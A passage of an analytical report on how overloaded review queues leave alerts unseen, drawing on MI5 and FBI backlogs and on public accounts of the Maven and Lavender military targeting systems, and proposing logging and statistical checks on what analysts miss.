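Twice in the months before the bombing, MI5 also received intelligence that it interpreted as relating to innocent activity or ordinary crime. Its review called the decision not to reopen the case finely balanced, and thought an investigation was unlikely to have stopped the plot. The public inquiry was more critical. In 2023 its chairman, John Saunders, found that MI5 had missed a significant opportunity to take action that might have prevented the attack. An MI5 officer had seen a possible national security concern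 in one piece of intelligence, but didn't discuss it with colleagues straight away or write the report that day. Saunders could not say whether faster action would have prevented the attack.

The failure Saunders described came after someone had looked at that intelligence, when it should have moved quickly to the people who could act on it, so better sorting alone would not have solved the problem.

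MI5 knew of three of the 2017 attackers beforehand, and two of them, Abedi and the Westminster attacker Khalid Masood, were closed subjects. Anderson warns that using these cases to argue for moving investigators from active subjects to closed ones would introduce selection bias, because the cases include only attacks that succeeded. Most of the people behind the 20 Islamist plots that the authorities had foiled since 2013 were under active investigation, and those investigations were generally how MI5 learned of the plots.

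The foiled plots are a biased sample too, since investigators are more likely to find plots where they are looking. But even the completed attacks suggest a higher risk among active subjects, relative to the size of each group. One of about 3,000 active subjects carried out an attack, compared with two of about 20,000 closed ones. The rate was about three times as high for active subjects, although three attackers are far too few for a reliable estimate.

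Two years later, Anderson (2019), in *2017 terrorist attacks MI5 and CTP reviews implementation stock-take*, reported that MI5 and the police had completed 63% of 104 recommendations and were on track with another 22%. They had made good progress in managing closed subjects. Nobody had yet authoritatively assessed whether the changes worked or what other work the staff could have done instead. Completed attacks are so rare that counting them can't show whether a new way of setting priorities is better.

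### The FBI's unreviewed recordings

FBI linguists listen to intercepted calls in foreign languages, and the bureau gives each counterterrorism case one of five priority levels. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Federal Bureau of Investigation's Foreign Language Translation Program Follow-Up* (2005) put the backlog of counterterrorism audio at 8,354 hours in March 2005, about 1.5% of what the FBI had collected. None of the backlog came from cases at the highest priority level, while 72% came from the second level and 27% from the third.

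The FBI's *Press Response Regarding OIG Audit on Language Services* (2005) quoted the finding about the highest priority level as one of the improvements. That finding suggests that the priority system was protecting the top cases, but the total backlog had more than tripled since July 2004. An empty backlog at that level also doesn't show that linguists reviewed the material promptly. When auditors checked eight offices on three days in April 2005, three had not reviewed all their high-priority material within 24 hours.

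The fourth and fifth priority levels held only about 1% of the backlog, although strict priority would normally leave the largest share of unreviewed material at the bottom. The most likely explanation is that the FBI recorded little in those cases, but the public text doesn't give the amount collected at each level, so readers can't tell whether a second-level recording had a better chance of review than a fifth-level one.

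By the FBI's unadjusted figures, linguists had not reviewed 7% of the counterterrorism audio collected since October 2001, compared with 33% of the counterintelligence audio, which mostly concerns foreign spies. The Department of Justice (2010) later told Congress that the FBI aimed to review all counterterrorism audio but lacked the resources to do the same for counterintelligence. The FBI therefore deliberately accepted starvation, expecting some lower-priority material to go unreviewed.

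The FBI had earlier set its top priority too widely. In July 2002, it told its offices to review all material in every Al Qaeda case within 12 hours. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the FBI's deputy director later called this goal unreasonable because there were too few linguists and not every Al Qaeda case was of the highest priority. The FBI then kept the 12-hour goal only for the highest-priority material, whatever the case was about.

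The FBI had a shortage even though it appeared to have enough linguists in total. Its planning standard assumed that one full-time linguist could review 1,000 hours of audio or 50,000 pages of text a year. At that rate, about 820 linguists could have covered all the counterterrorism and counterintelligence material collected in fiscal year 2004, and the FBI had 1,214 in April 2004. Many were contractors who may not have worked full time, and linguists also worked on criminal cases. More importantly, a linguist who knows only Spanish can't clear a backlog in Arabic. By March 2005, the FBI had reached its target staffing in 23 of 52 languages. A team whose members can't all review the same material needs to calculate capacity separately for each specialism, because the total can look sufficient while one group falls further behind.

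The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2010) summarises a third audit, from 2009, which found that the FBI had not reviewed 31% of the electronic files it collected between fiscal years 2006 and 2008 (14.2 million of 46 million). It had also not reviewed 25% of the audio it collected between 2003 and 2008 (1.2 million of 4.8 million hours). By then, significant amounts of unreviewed material came from the two highest-priority categories of cases.

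According to Talking Points Memo's *IG Report*, 740 hours of the unreviewed audio in 2008 belonged to two of the FBI's highest-priority counterterrorism investigations. The inspector general's summary refers to two categories, not two investigations, so the hours may have come from more cases. By the FBI's standard, one linguist could review 740 hours in less than nine months. The FBI had 1,298 linguists, so this backlog suggests a problem with languages, record-keeping or the handling of particular cases more than an overall shortage of staff.

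The FBI disputed how the auditors counted. Fine (2010), in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice*, told Congress that the raw data showed nearly 47,000 hours of unreviewed counterterrorism audio, while the FBI's adjusted figure was 4,770. The FBI had removed duplicates, recordings from inactive cases and English-only recordings, among other recordings. Fine accepted some of its reasons, but nobody had verified the adjusted data, which covered only one of the FBI's collection systems. He thought the true figure was probably between the two. To clear the backlog in a year, the FBI would have needed about 47 linguists by the raw count or five by the adjusted count.

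The dispute over electronic files was about what counts as a review. The Department of Justice said that automated tools selected the files worth opening, and that reading every file would waste resources. That is a fair defence of ranking, but it depends on how well the tools ranked the files, and the Department gave no figures on this. The audit also contained no specific case in which a delay had kept the FBI from detecting a potential terrorist as quickly as possible, as Savage (2009) noted in *F.B.I. Is Slow to Translate Intelligence, Report Says*.

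### Raising priority with age

The best-known remedy for starvation is ageing, in which an alert gains priority as it waits. Suppose the example team treats every medium alert as if it had arrived four hours earlier, and every high alert as if it had arrived eight hours earlier. Analysts then open the alert with the earliest adjusted arrival time.

Nothing changes for the first four hours. Then the oldest low alerts start to outrank new medium ones, and after about nine hours they outrank new high ones too. By the end of the shift, the high alerts that analysts open have been waiting for nearly two hours. If the same volume continued into the next shift, that wait would grow by about 38 minutes every hour.

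| Rule | High opened (of 240) | Medium opened (of 168) | Low opened (of 792) | Real alerts reached (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | 240 | 168 | 24 | 49 |
| Four places an hour for low alerts | 240 | 144 | 48 | 48 |
| Ageing | 203 | 86 | 143 | 40 |
| Order of arrival | 86 | 60 | 285 | 22 |

Ageing adds no review time, so the older alerts it moves up the queue displace more important ones, and the team reviews about nine fewer real alerts a shift. The longer the overload lasts, the closer the review order gets to order of arrival.

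Ageing works much better when the overload is temporary. If a rush lasts an hour and the team then has time to catch up, analysts will still review every alert, and ageing prevents a few from waiting far longer than the rest. A team with a permanent backlog could cap the ageing bonus so that a low alert can overtake other low alerts and some medium ones, but never a high one.

Ageing also needs a record of when each item arrived. In 2005, the FBI still had no way to assess the age of its translation backlog. Its new tracking system held only data uploaded since 1 September 2004, so it could miss older recordings that nobody had reviewed.

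### Reserved places and expiry dates

A team can instead guarantee each class a few places. If the example team reserves four places an hour for low alerts, it opens 48 low alerts per shift instead of 24, and opens 24 fewer medium alerts. Based on the table above, it would find about one fewer real alert per shift. But it would still open four low alerts an hour when high arrivals rise to 24 an hour, and it would keep learning what the low class contains, especially if it picks those alerts at random.

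In such a rush, analysts would open 24 high alerts, four low ones and only eight of the 14 medium ones, so the guarantee would displace only medium alerts. The guaranteed places should therefore go back to the other classes when there are too few low alerts to fill them, and a manager should be able to suspend the guarantee in an emergency.

Reserved places can also protect a region, a sensor or a type of object that would otherwise never reach the top. But every office may then ask for its own share. Once a team has promised all 36 places, its priorities determine only the order within each share.

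Expiry dates, by contrast, remove alerts that are no longer worth opening. A boat detected 12 hours ago has probably moved. Under strict priority, analysts open only a few low-priority alerts, at the end of the shift. If they take the oldest first, those alerts date from the shift's first 22 minutes. Opening the newest first would take no more time and give them fresher information, but they would never reach the older ones. For alerts about things that don't move, such as buildings, age matters much less and the expiry date can be later.

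Records should distinguish alerts that expired without review from alerts that an analyst dismissed. The FBI's systems for collecting recordings had limited storage and automatically deleted old sessions to make room for new ones, sometimes including sessions that nobody had reviewed. The FBI archived the deleted sessions, but afterwards it was difficult to tell which of them a linguist had heard. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reports that in the 2004 audit, three of eight offices had Al Qaeda sessions that the system may have deleted before anyone listened to them. By 2005, the auditors found no such deletions of counterterrorism material, but the system had deleted unreviewed counterintelligence sessions at six of the eight offices.

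The storage limit acted as an expiry date that no one had chosen, and it was most likely to affect the busiest offices. A team that sets its own expiry dates can choose a different one for each class of alert, keep the original data, and count how many alerts in each class expire unread.

### Merging duplicates

Merging duplicates is one of the few remedies that can help every class of alert. If a quarter of the 24 high alerts in a busy hour are repeat detections of objects already in the queue, merging them leaves 18. By the waiting-time formula, medium alerts then wait 30 minutes on average instead of building up a growing backlog, and analysts have time for four low alerts an hour instead of none.

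The main danger is merging alerts for separate objects that look alike. Two launchers parked side by side may appear as one alert, and an analyst who dismisses the first image would dismiss both. A later sighting of the same object may also show a change, such as a vehicle having moved or others having joined it. It is safer for the software to show one alert with all its sightings attached, and to return it to the queue if something important changes.

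Duplicates also distort the figures that managers use to ask for staff. The Department of Justice said when one FBI office transferred recordings to another, or someone reloaded them for more analysis, the auditors counted them as unreviewed without checking whether a linguist had already heard them. If the original and its copies share an identifier, one review can clear them all, and the agency and its auditors can agree on the size of the backlog.

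### Closing alerts formally

A team can close low-priority items instead of letting them fall down the queue. MI5 does this with people. When it closes a subject, it records the remaining risk on a scale from low to high. Since 2015 it has also had rules meant to stop new intelligence from going unread because it is attached to a file that nobody monitors.

The advantage of individual decisions is that a person makes them and others can question them later, but they take time. A December 2010 review recommended closing Masood's file, but MI5 didn't formally close it until October 2012. If closing a low alert took two minutes, the example team would need more than 25 hours of work to close the 768 it leaves unread each shift. For short-lived machine detections, a bulk rule that a manager approves and reviews is more realistic.

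Closing a case safely also depends on being able to reopen it. MI5 kept some coverage of Abedi that could pick up new activity, which its review praised as good practice. The same review found that MI5 had missed a chance to put him on a watch list at ports after he travelled to Libya in April 2017. The listing would have triggered an alert when he flew back four days before the bombing, and police could have questioned and searched him at the airport.

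Such triggers suit closed cases because they take no analyst time until something happens. But they can easily create a new queue. If 1% of 20,000 closed subjects set off a trigger each month, analysts would have 200 more cases to review, so the team has to set aside time for them in advance.

A trigger also has to reach the right person, because no sorting rule can help with an item that never enters the queue. In June 2016, Italian authorities asked MI5 what it knew about Youssef Zaghba, later one of the London Bridge attackers. The request went to the wrong mailbox, and MI5 has no record of answering it. MI5 says it had nothing on Zaghba to report, so a reply might have changed little.

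### Bringing in extra staff

Extra analysts solve the problem directly during a short rush. A fourth analyst would let the example team open 48 alerts an hour. If 24 high alerts arrived each hour, the team could open every high and medium alert and ten low ones. If the fourth analyst arrived only after a 12-hour rush, when 24 medium alerts had piled up, the team would clear them in less than two hours once arrivals returned to normal, compared with about 12 hours for the original three analysts.

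This works only if the extra people are already trained and cleared. Between October 2004 and March 2005, the FBI's counterterrorism audio backlog grew by about 960 hours a month, based on monthly figures in an audit by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. By the FBI's planning standard, 11 or 12 more full-time linguists would have stopped the growth. But the auditors found that hiring a contract linguist took 16 months on average, and 19 months in the years to 2008. A backlog of job applications contributed to the shortage of linguists. A consulting firm that studied the hiring process found that applications spent over 70% of the time waiting for somebody to work on them, even without counting the security clearance decision.

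Borrowing people from other work is faster, but that work then has to wait. In 2016 and 2017, MI5 concentrated on its most urgent cases partly by suspending less urgent ones, such as Butt's. Reviewing past cases also takes staff. MI5 assigned the equivalent of 35 full-time employees for 16 weeks to its reviews of the 2017 attacks, while it was exceptionally busy.

The reviews recommended sharing more of MI5's knowledge with neighbourhood police and other agencies so they could help manage the risk from closed subjects. According to Anderson, pilots of this approach had taken much effort for limited reward by early 2019. The government had by then extended the pilots into 2020 before deciding how to use them. New partners need training, access to data and someone to answer their questions, so at first they may take up more of the experts' time than they save.

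## Deciding how long to spend on each alert

A team that can't finish its list can stop early, or it can spend less time on each alert and get further down. In the example, the three analysts have 1,728 usable minutes between them. They can open 432 alerts at four minutes each, 576 at three minutes or 864 at two, but they will probably make more mistakes as they speed up.

### Four, three or two minutes

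The table applies the three speeds to the 1,200-alert queue, using the score bands from the earlier calculation. The rates at which analysts recognise real alerts and wrongly accept false ones are assumptions.

| Minutes per alert | Effective cutoff | Real alerts reached | Recognised (assumed) | Real alerts confirmed | False alerts accepted (assumed rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.66 | 49 of 60 | 90% | 44 | 4 (1%) |
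| 3 | 0.59 | 53 of 60 | 85% | 45 | 16 (3%) |
| 2 | 0.49 | 57 of 60 | 70% | 40 | 65 (8%) |

At two minutes per alert, the analysts reach eight more real alerts than at four but confirm four fewer, because they dismiss 17 of the real ones they open. Most of the alerts they accept are false. At these rates, two minutes is the worst choice however serious a mistake is.

The choice between three and four minutes depends on how bad a false acceptance is compared with a missed real alert. If c is that ratio, a team can compare speeds with this formula:

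net value = real alerts confirmed − c × false alerts accepted

Cutting review time from four minutes to three per alert finds about one more real alert and adds about 12 false acceptances, so the faster speed is better only if c is less than about 1/12. That may be true of a whale survey, where a false acceptance means somebody has to look at a picture again, but it is very unlikely where an accepted alert can lead to an air strike.

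When false acceptances are very harmful, even four minutes may be too short. At six minutes, the team opens 288 alerts, 43 of them real. If analysts recognise 93% of the real alerts and accept 0.5% of the false ones, they confirm 40 real alerts and accept about one false one. That is about four fewer confirmed real alerts than at four minutes and two or three fewer false acceptances, so six minutes is better when c is above about 1.7.

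All these results depend on how quickly accuracy falls as review time shrinks, which varies with the material. The novices who searched for Chinese missile sites did well with barely a second per candidate, presumably because the sites have a distinctive layout. Judging what a building is for or who is inside a car takes longer. Shorter looks could also increase trust bias, since an analyst with no time to study a picture has to rely mostly on its score. A team can measure how quickly its own accuracy falls by having analysts review alerts with known answers at several speeds.

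### Saving time without rushing the judgment

Analysts can spend more time on some alerts than on others. Suppose they look at each one for a minute, discard those that are plainly false and spend another four minutes on each of the rest. If they discard 70% of false alerts and, by mistake, 5% of real ones in the first minute, the team gets through 720 alerts in the shift. Of the 55 real alerts among them, it mistakenly discards about three and confirms about 47, more than it would by spending any fixed amount of time on every alert.

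The team also accepts between two and seven false alerts. It accepts two if the quick look removes its share of the false alerts that would fool a full review, and seven if it removes none of them. The method would do worse if real objects were hard to spot at first glance, as camouflaged vehicles are.

Software can also save time by gathering the evidence an analyst needs. CSIS quotes Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, as saying staff used to spend about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. At that ratio, an analyst would spend about seven seconds of a four-minute review on analysis.

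Suppose analysts in the example spend half of each four-minute review finding maps and older images, and software does that work for them. They can then review 864 alerts with the accuracy of a four-minute review. They would confirm about 51 real alerts and accept eight false ones. If they had instead rushed their judgments to review the same number, they would have confirmed 40 real alerts and accepted 65 false ones. A military system that speeds up targeting could resemble either case, and you can't tell which from the total time saved.

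### What is public about Maven Smart System

The Pentagon uses the name Maven for more than one system. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) distinguishes NGA Maven, which analyses imagery, from Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many kinds of source. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS.

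In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven Smart System, a user can select a detected target, compare the forces available to strike it by time, distance and fuel, order the strike and watch the result in the same software. An algorithm proposes and ranks those forces. This is the best-documented ranking in the system, and it covers what to strike with rather than which detections to check first.

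The system reportedly also ranks targets. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that commanders can generate lists of targets, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Reece (2026) quotes a Washington Post report in which two unnamed people said that Maven, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets in Iran and prioritised them by importance. But Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude helped coordinate Maven's other parts and did not directly recommend targets.

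None of these accounts explains how the software measures importance or whether confidence affects the order. There is also no public information on whether the detections awaiting validation are ranked, how far down any such list people get, how long they spend on each detection or how many they reject. Without these details, outsiders can't calculate an effective cutoff for Maven or tell whether it has one.

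The number of users is better documented. In *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, Harper (2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who said the system had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. Not all of them review targets. Edwards (2026) reports in *Cameron Stanley* that by then the Pentagon was also using the system for logistics, readiness and budgeting.

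The best public figure for detections is still millions a day across all of NGA, which its then director mentioned in a May 2025 speech (Whitworth, 2025, *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*). He also said that NGA Maven had 20,000 active users. CSIS gives the same number for Maven Smart System, so published figures for the two systems are easy to confuse.

Whitworth said that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. He didn't say how many people would share the work, but he described a team of 20 at Fort Bragg that had matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell with more than 2,000 people. If 20 people split the 1,000 decisions equally, they would have 72 seconds for each. To spend four minutes on each decision, the unit would need about 67 people.

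The Maven Smart System was still spreading in late 2026. In March, the deputy defense secretary had ordered the Pentagon to make it a program of record, a formal acquisition program with a place in the budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). In November, the Coast Guard was pursuing it, according to *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

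### What a false acceptance can cost

During the US campaign against Iran, Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. That averages about 340 a day, but the rate doesn't show how carefully anyone checked the targets, because many people work on them at the same time and planners can prepare lists before a war begins.

CSIS writes that the system can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but it presents evidence only on speed and staffing and gives no error rates. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, argues that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

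Shabibi describes a strike near Barisha, Syria, in October 2019, during a US special forces raid on the compound of the Islamic State's leader. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

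If Barakat was telling the truth, the software still detected the vehicle correctly, and the mistake was in judging who was inside. A detector's confidence that an object is a vehicle is no evidence of who is in it, so a reviewer who checks only the label can approve a correct detection and still contribute to civilian deaths.

More review time helps only if analysts use it to look at evidence that could change their minds. On 28 February 2026, a US missile struck a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a neighbouring military base, but was fenced off from it some time between 2013 and 2016. US intelligence records apparently didn't show the change. Spending twice as long on the same outdated record probably wouldn't have revealed the mistake, but checking a recent image might have.

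Defense One treats the strike as a sign that Maven let the military generate targets faster than people could validate them. Klare calls AI's role unclear, citing officials who blamed human error and told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have been the cause. Both explanations could be partly right, since people are more likely to overlook an outdated record when they have less time to check it. However, the public evidence doesn't show how long anyone spent on this target.

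### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender is an Israeli military intelligence system. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) made it public, drawing on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) uses testimony from the same six officers, so it does not independently confirm their account. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject the central claims.

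According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. People with high ratings became potential targets, and the system marked 37,000 people at its peak.

The officers also said that the threshold for a strike changed. A senior officer whom +972 calls B. said that on days without targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". +972 explains in brackets that these were days when no one's rating was high enough to authorise a strike. B. said that people were shouting at the officers to bring more targets.

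B. also said that the number of people marked depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is", and a broader definition brought in police and civil defence workers. Unlike lowering the threshold, which means acting on weaker evidence, broadening the definition changes what the evidence is supposed to prove. A military could mark thousands more people by broadening the definition while keeping the threshold at 80.

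The officers said that about two weeks into the war, the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists after staff checked a random sample of several hundred targets and found 90% accuracy. That figure would apply only to the threshold and definition in force when they drew the sample. Adding people with lower ratings would normally reduce accuracy.

The reported total also raises doubts about the 90% accuracy figure. If 90% of the 37,000 were militants, the list would have included about 33,000 militants, but pre-war estimates put Hamas's military wing at 25,000 to 30,000. The difference may be because Lavender also covered Palestinian Islamic Jihad, because the estimates were too low, or because accuracy was below 90% when the list was at its longest.

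B. claimed to spend 20 seconds on each target and to do "dozens of them every day". B. checked only that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. This check could catch a woman Lavender had marked by mistake, but it would pass every wrongly marked man. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from militants giving their phones to a son, a brother or another man, and the check would miss all of those. Spending two minutes on the same check would have made little difference.

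These numbers also suggest that a shortage of review time was not the only reason the checks were so short. Even 100 checks of 20 seconds would take only 33 minutes, although B. may have had other duties. Another officer gave a different reason, saying that it wasn't worth investing manpower and time in a junior militant. A target's low rank is a good reason to accept missing him but a poor reason to check less carefully, because a civilian mistaken for a junior militant is harmed as much as one mistaken for a commander. The officers also said that the army usually struck these targets at home, so a mistake could kill a whole family.

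Their accounts are not entirely consistent. One officer said that mass strikes on junior militants took place only in the first week or two of the war, but others said that automatic use was approved at about the end of that period. They may have been describing different stages or remembering the dates differently.

### The Israeli military's reply

On a web page published in June 2024 and last updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says it is completely false that its systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them for strikes that breach international law. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and says it is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the IDF may attack. In its 2024 statement to The Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that tries to predict whether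 a person is a terrorist.

The IDF describes several stages of human review:

1. A trained and authorised intelligence analyst identifies the target. The analyst may not rely solely on a person's presence in Lavender, and must independently examine any suggestion from Habsora, or "the Gospel", a separate tool that points analysts to buildings and other objects.
2. An authorised intelligence officer approves the identification.
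3. Staff from other professions contribute operational, legal and humanitarian assessments.
4. An operational commander, who is not the person who identified the target, decides whether to strike.

For each strike, the rules also require attackers to take feasible precautions and assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm. They don't allow strikes on a whole category of people without these individual assessments.

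Staff who followed these rules would have done more than a 20-second check of a target's sex. The officers said that in practice this was the only check on whether a junior target was a militant, and that an examination of likely civilian harm followed. The two sides therefore disagree about both what the system does and how people used it.

Neither side has published logs of what each analyst opened, how long they spent on it and what they decided, which would be much stronger evidence for either account. The officers are anonymous, and the statements about the lower threshold and the 20 seconds both come from B. The IDF's page sets out what staff must do, but gives no minimum review time and no figures for how often analysts reject a suggestion. It also describes the regulations now in force, and the IDF says there that it updates its procedure as needed, so the page is limited evidence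 of what happened in October 2023.

### When demand sets the cutoff

Review time sets the example team's effective cutoff, but if B.'s account is accurate, the threshold in Gaza was changed to supply enough targets.

Both can fall on a quiet day, but with very different results. Suppose only 600 alerts arrive in a shift, 30 of them real. The example team still opens 432 alerts at four minutes each, so its cutoff falls from 0.66 to about 0.49. The analysts review the extra alerts fully and reject nearly all the false ones. They accept about 30 alerts instead of the usual 48, and about 26 of the 30 are real.

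Suppose a commander requires analysts to accept 48 alerts every shift. The queue contains only 30 real alerts, so at least 18 of the accepted ones must be false, however skilled the analysts are.

Demand can also cause harm on an ordinary day by making analysts work faster. With the usual 1,200 alerts, the team accepts 48 when it spends four minutes on each, 61 at three minutes and 105 at two. If the commander wants 100, the team can deliver them by spending two minutes on each alert. The commander then receives more than twice as many alerts as at four minutes, but four fewer real ones.

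A commander can ask for more work without creating this pressure by counting dismissals as well as acceptances. The Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour counts both, so a unit could meet it on a day with no real targets, although it might still have to rush. If the unit had a quota for accepted targets instead, it could meet it that day only by accepting false ones.

A team's effective cutoff may fall without anyone noticing, but somebody has to decide to lower a threshold for attack, and that person may not be senior. One of +972's sources described taking the initiative to add about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets were at home, because the number of attacks had fallen. The source said the decision seemed serious in retrospect, and that such decisions "were not made at high levels". Under the IDF's published rules, each of those people would still have needed an analyst's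 identification, an intelligence officer's approval and a commander's decision before any strike.

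## Checking what a queue leaves unseen

The worked example gives the number of real alerts that nobody opened, but the manager of a working queue knows only what analysts confirmed. To estimate what the analysts missed, the team needs to keep a good log and deliberately review some alerts below the cutoff.

### What to log

The software should keep a record of every alert, including those that nobody opens.

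| Field | Reason to keep it |
|---|---|
| Rank and score when the alert appeared on screen, and again when someone opened it | Both can change as other alerts arrive |
| Detector version and sort order in use | Either can change what a given rank means |
| Whether and when an analyst opened it | Shows which alerts people reached and which they skipped |
| Seconds spent | Helps to tell a review from a glance |
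| Decision | Confirmed, dismissed, escalated or none |
| Time of expiry | Separates expired alerts from those still waiting |

A team can't reliably work out the ranks afterwards. The Microsoft system that Freitas and colleagues describe rescores an incident whenever new evidence arrives, usually within seconds. Freitas and colleagues also used records of when people opened and re-sorted the queue, and found that users kept the default order in 97.4% of 354,403 sessions. Those users may still have skipped incidents, so a team also needs to log which ones they opened.

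Time spent is a rough measure of review, because an analyst can leave an alert open during a phone call. But an analyst who spends two seconds on an alert that normally takes four minutes has hardly reviewed it.

The log needs separate codes for alerts that analysts never opened and alerts they opened and dismissed, although both end in no action. If it marks both as "closed", a manager can't tell whether missed alerts call for more review time or better judgment.

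Using a single code for unreviewed and rejected alerts also treats missing evidence as a negative finding. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016) point out in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback* that a search result without a click may still be relevant. Expert judging has a similar problem, because experts usually judge only the most promising documents and researchers then treat the rest as irrelevant.

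Alerts that someone opened without deciding on them, like most of those in the Sandia log, need their own code, and so do alerts that a rule hid. According to Ndichu and colleagues, overloaded security analysts resort to blanket suppression rules and skim by severity, which creates blind spots that attackers can exploit.

### A one-page shift report

A manager can write a short report from these records at the end of each shift. The figures below fit the example queue, but the numbers for undecided and expired alerts are invented.

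| Measure | This shift |
|---|---|
| Alerts in the queue | 1,200 |
| Review depth | Rank 432 |
| Alerts opened down to that rank | 432 of 432 |
| Stated threshold | 0.30 |
| Effective cutoff | 0.66 |
| Highest score left unopened | 0.66 |
| Confirmed / dismissed / no decision | 48 / 372 / 12 |
| Not opened | 768 (64%) |
| Of these, expired / still waiting | 310 / 458 |
| Uninvestigated rate | 65% |

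The uninvestigated rate is slightly higher than the share of unopened alerts because it includes the 12 that analysts opened but didn't decide.

Comparing the highest unopened score with the lowest opened score is a check on the cutoff. Here the two match, so the team worked in order. A much higher unopened score, such as 0.93, would show that the team had skipped promising alerts.

The report should also break down the unopened alerts by category, again with invented figures here.

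| Category | Alerts | Not opened | Share not opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | 480 | 240 | 50% |
| Vehicles in the open | 520 | 364 | 70% |
| Missile launchers | 80 | 44 | 55% |
| Vehicles under trees | 120 | 120 | 100% |

Although the overall figure is 64%, nobody looked at any of the vehicles under trees. Perhaps the detector gives low scores to partly hidden objects. If the same row shows 100% for several shifts, the team has in effect stopped looking for these vehicles without deciding to.

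### Separating position from content

Analysts confirm more alerts near the top of a queue partly because better alerts rank higher. To measure the effect of position alone, the team can have the software flip a coin before each shift to decide whether to swap the alerts at ranks 5 and 50. The team then compares how often analysts confirm the alerts that started at rank 5 when they stay there and when they move to rank 50. Because the swaps are random, the alerts that stay and the alerts that move should be equally good on average.

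Suppose analysts confirm 12% of these alerts at rank 5 and 6% at rank 50. If the whole difference comes from skipping, analysts examine alerts at rank 50 half as often as those at rank 5. Examination probability is also called propensity, so rank 50 has a propensity of 0.5 relative to rank 5.

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel ran such an experiment for seven days on a search engine for scientific articles. They swapped the top result with one at a random rank from 1 to 21. The lowest relative propensity they estimated was about 0.12.

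An alert queue has much less data than a search engine. To detect a difference between 12% and 6% reliably, a team would need about 350 alerts in each position. Swapping one pair per shift, the team would need about 700 shifts, or nearly a year at two shifts a day. Swapping ten pairs from nearby ranks each shift would shorten this to about five weeks. Even then, the estimated ratio of 0.5 between the two rates would have a 95% range of roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

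Swaps also delay the alerts they move down. At 36 alerts an hour, analysts reach rank 50 about 75 minutes after rank 5, so the software should not swap urgent alerts. Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions*, avoid deliberate swaps by using old logs from several ranking systems. These logs allow a comparison because different systems often put the same item at different ranks. The method works only if each system received the same mix of searches. A team testing two detector versions could meet that condition by randomly choosing which version to use on each shift.

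Alert logs record which alerts analysts opened, a major advantage over search logs, which normally record clicks but not what people looked at. Suppose similar alerts appear at ranks 5 and 50, and analysts confirm 12% of all alerts at rank 5 but only 6% at rank 50. If they opened every alert at rank 5 and half of those at rank 50, they confirmed 12% of the alerts they opened at each rank, so skipping explains the whole difference. If they opened every alert at both ranks, they must have judged similar alerts differently, perhaps because of trust bias or fatigue.

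### Weighting what analysts confirm

If skipping explains the difference, the team can correct for it by counting each confirmation at rank 50 twice. The general formula is:

estimated real alerts = sum of (1 ÷ propensity) over all confirmed alerts

Suppose analysts confirm 30 alerts around rank 5 and 10 around rank 50. Going by the raw counts, a quarter of the real alerts were around rank 50. Weighting doubles the second count to 20, so the estimated total is 50 real alerts, with 40% of them around rank 50.

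This method is called inverse propensity weighting. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel proved that it gives the right answer on average if the propensities are correct and every relevant item has some chance of being examined. In their simulations, a model trained on unweighted clicks hardly improved with more data, because the added clicks had the same bias. A model trained on weighted clicks kept improving and approached the performance of one trained on complete expert judgments.

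But with little data, the unweighted model did better. At a propensity of 0.12, one confirmation counts as more than eight, so a single mistake can distort the result, though capping the weights helped. The simulations also showed that setting small propensities too high did little harm, while setting them too low could do a lot. A team with only a few hundred confirmations should therefore prefer weights that are too small rather than too large.

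In a live test on the article search engine, the weighted model clearly beat the existing hand-tuned ranking. Later evidence, from search clicks at the Chinese company Baidu, is less encouraging. The earlier test on Baidu clicks, in which four corrections brought no overall gain, may have been flawed, because *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* reports that random order scored higher than every method in it. But in the paper's repeat of the comparison with cleaner data, corrections improved click predictions without consistently improving the ranking, as judged by experts. The choice of training objective and input data made a much larger difference.

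A model that better predicts which alerts analysts will confirm may only be better at predicting their habits, so a team should test any correction against expert verdicts on a sample of alerts.

### When confirmations are wrong

Weighting for examination assumes that every confirmation is correct. When analysts have trust bias, they wrongly confirm more alerts near the top of the queue, and giving those alerts less weight doesn't fully solve the problem.

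For the earlier alert with a 30% chance of being real, a good correction should recover that 30% from the confirmation rate at either rank.

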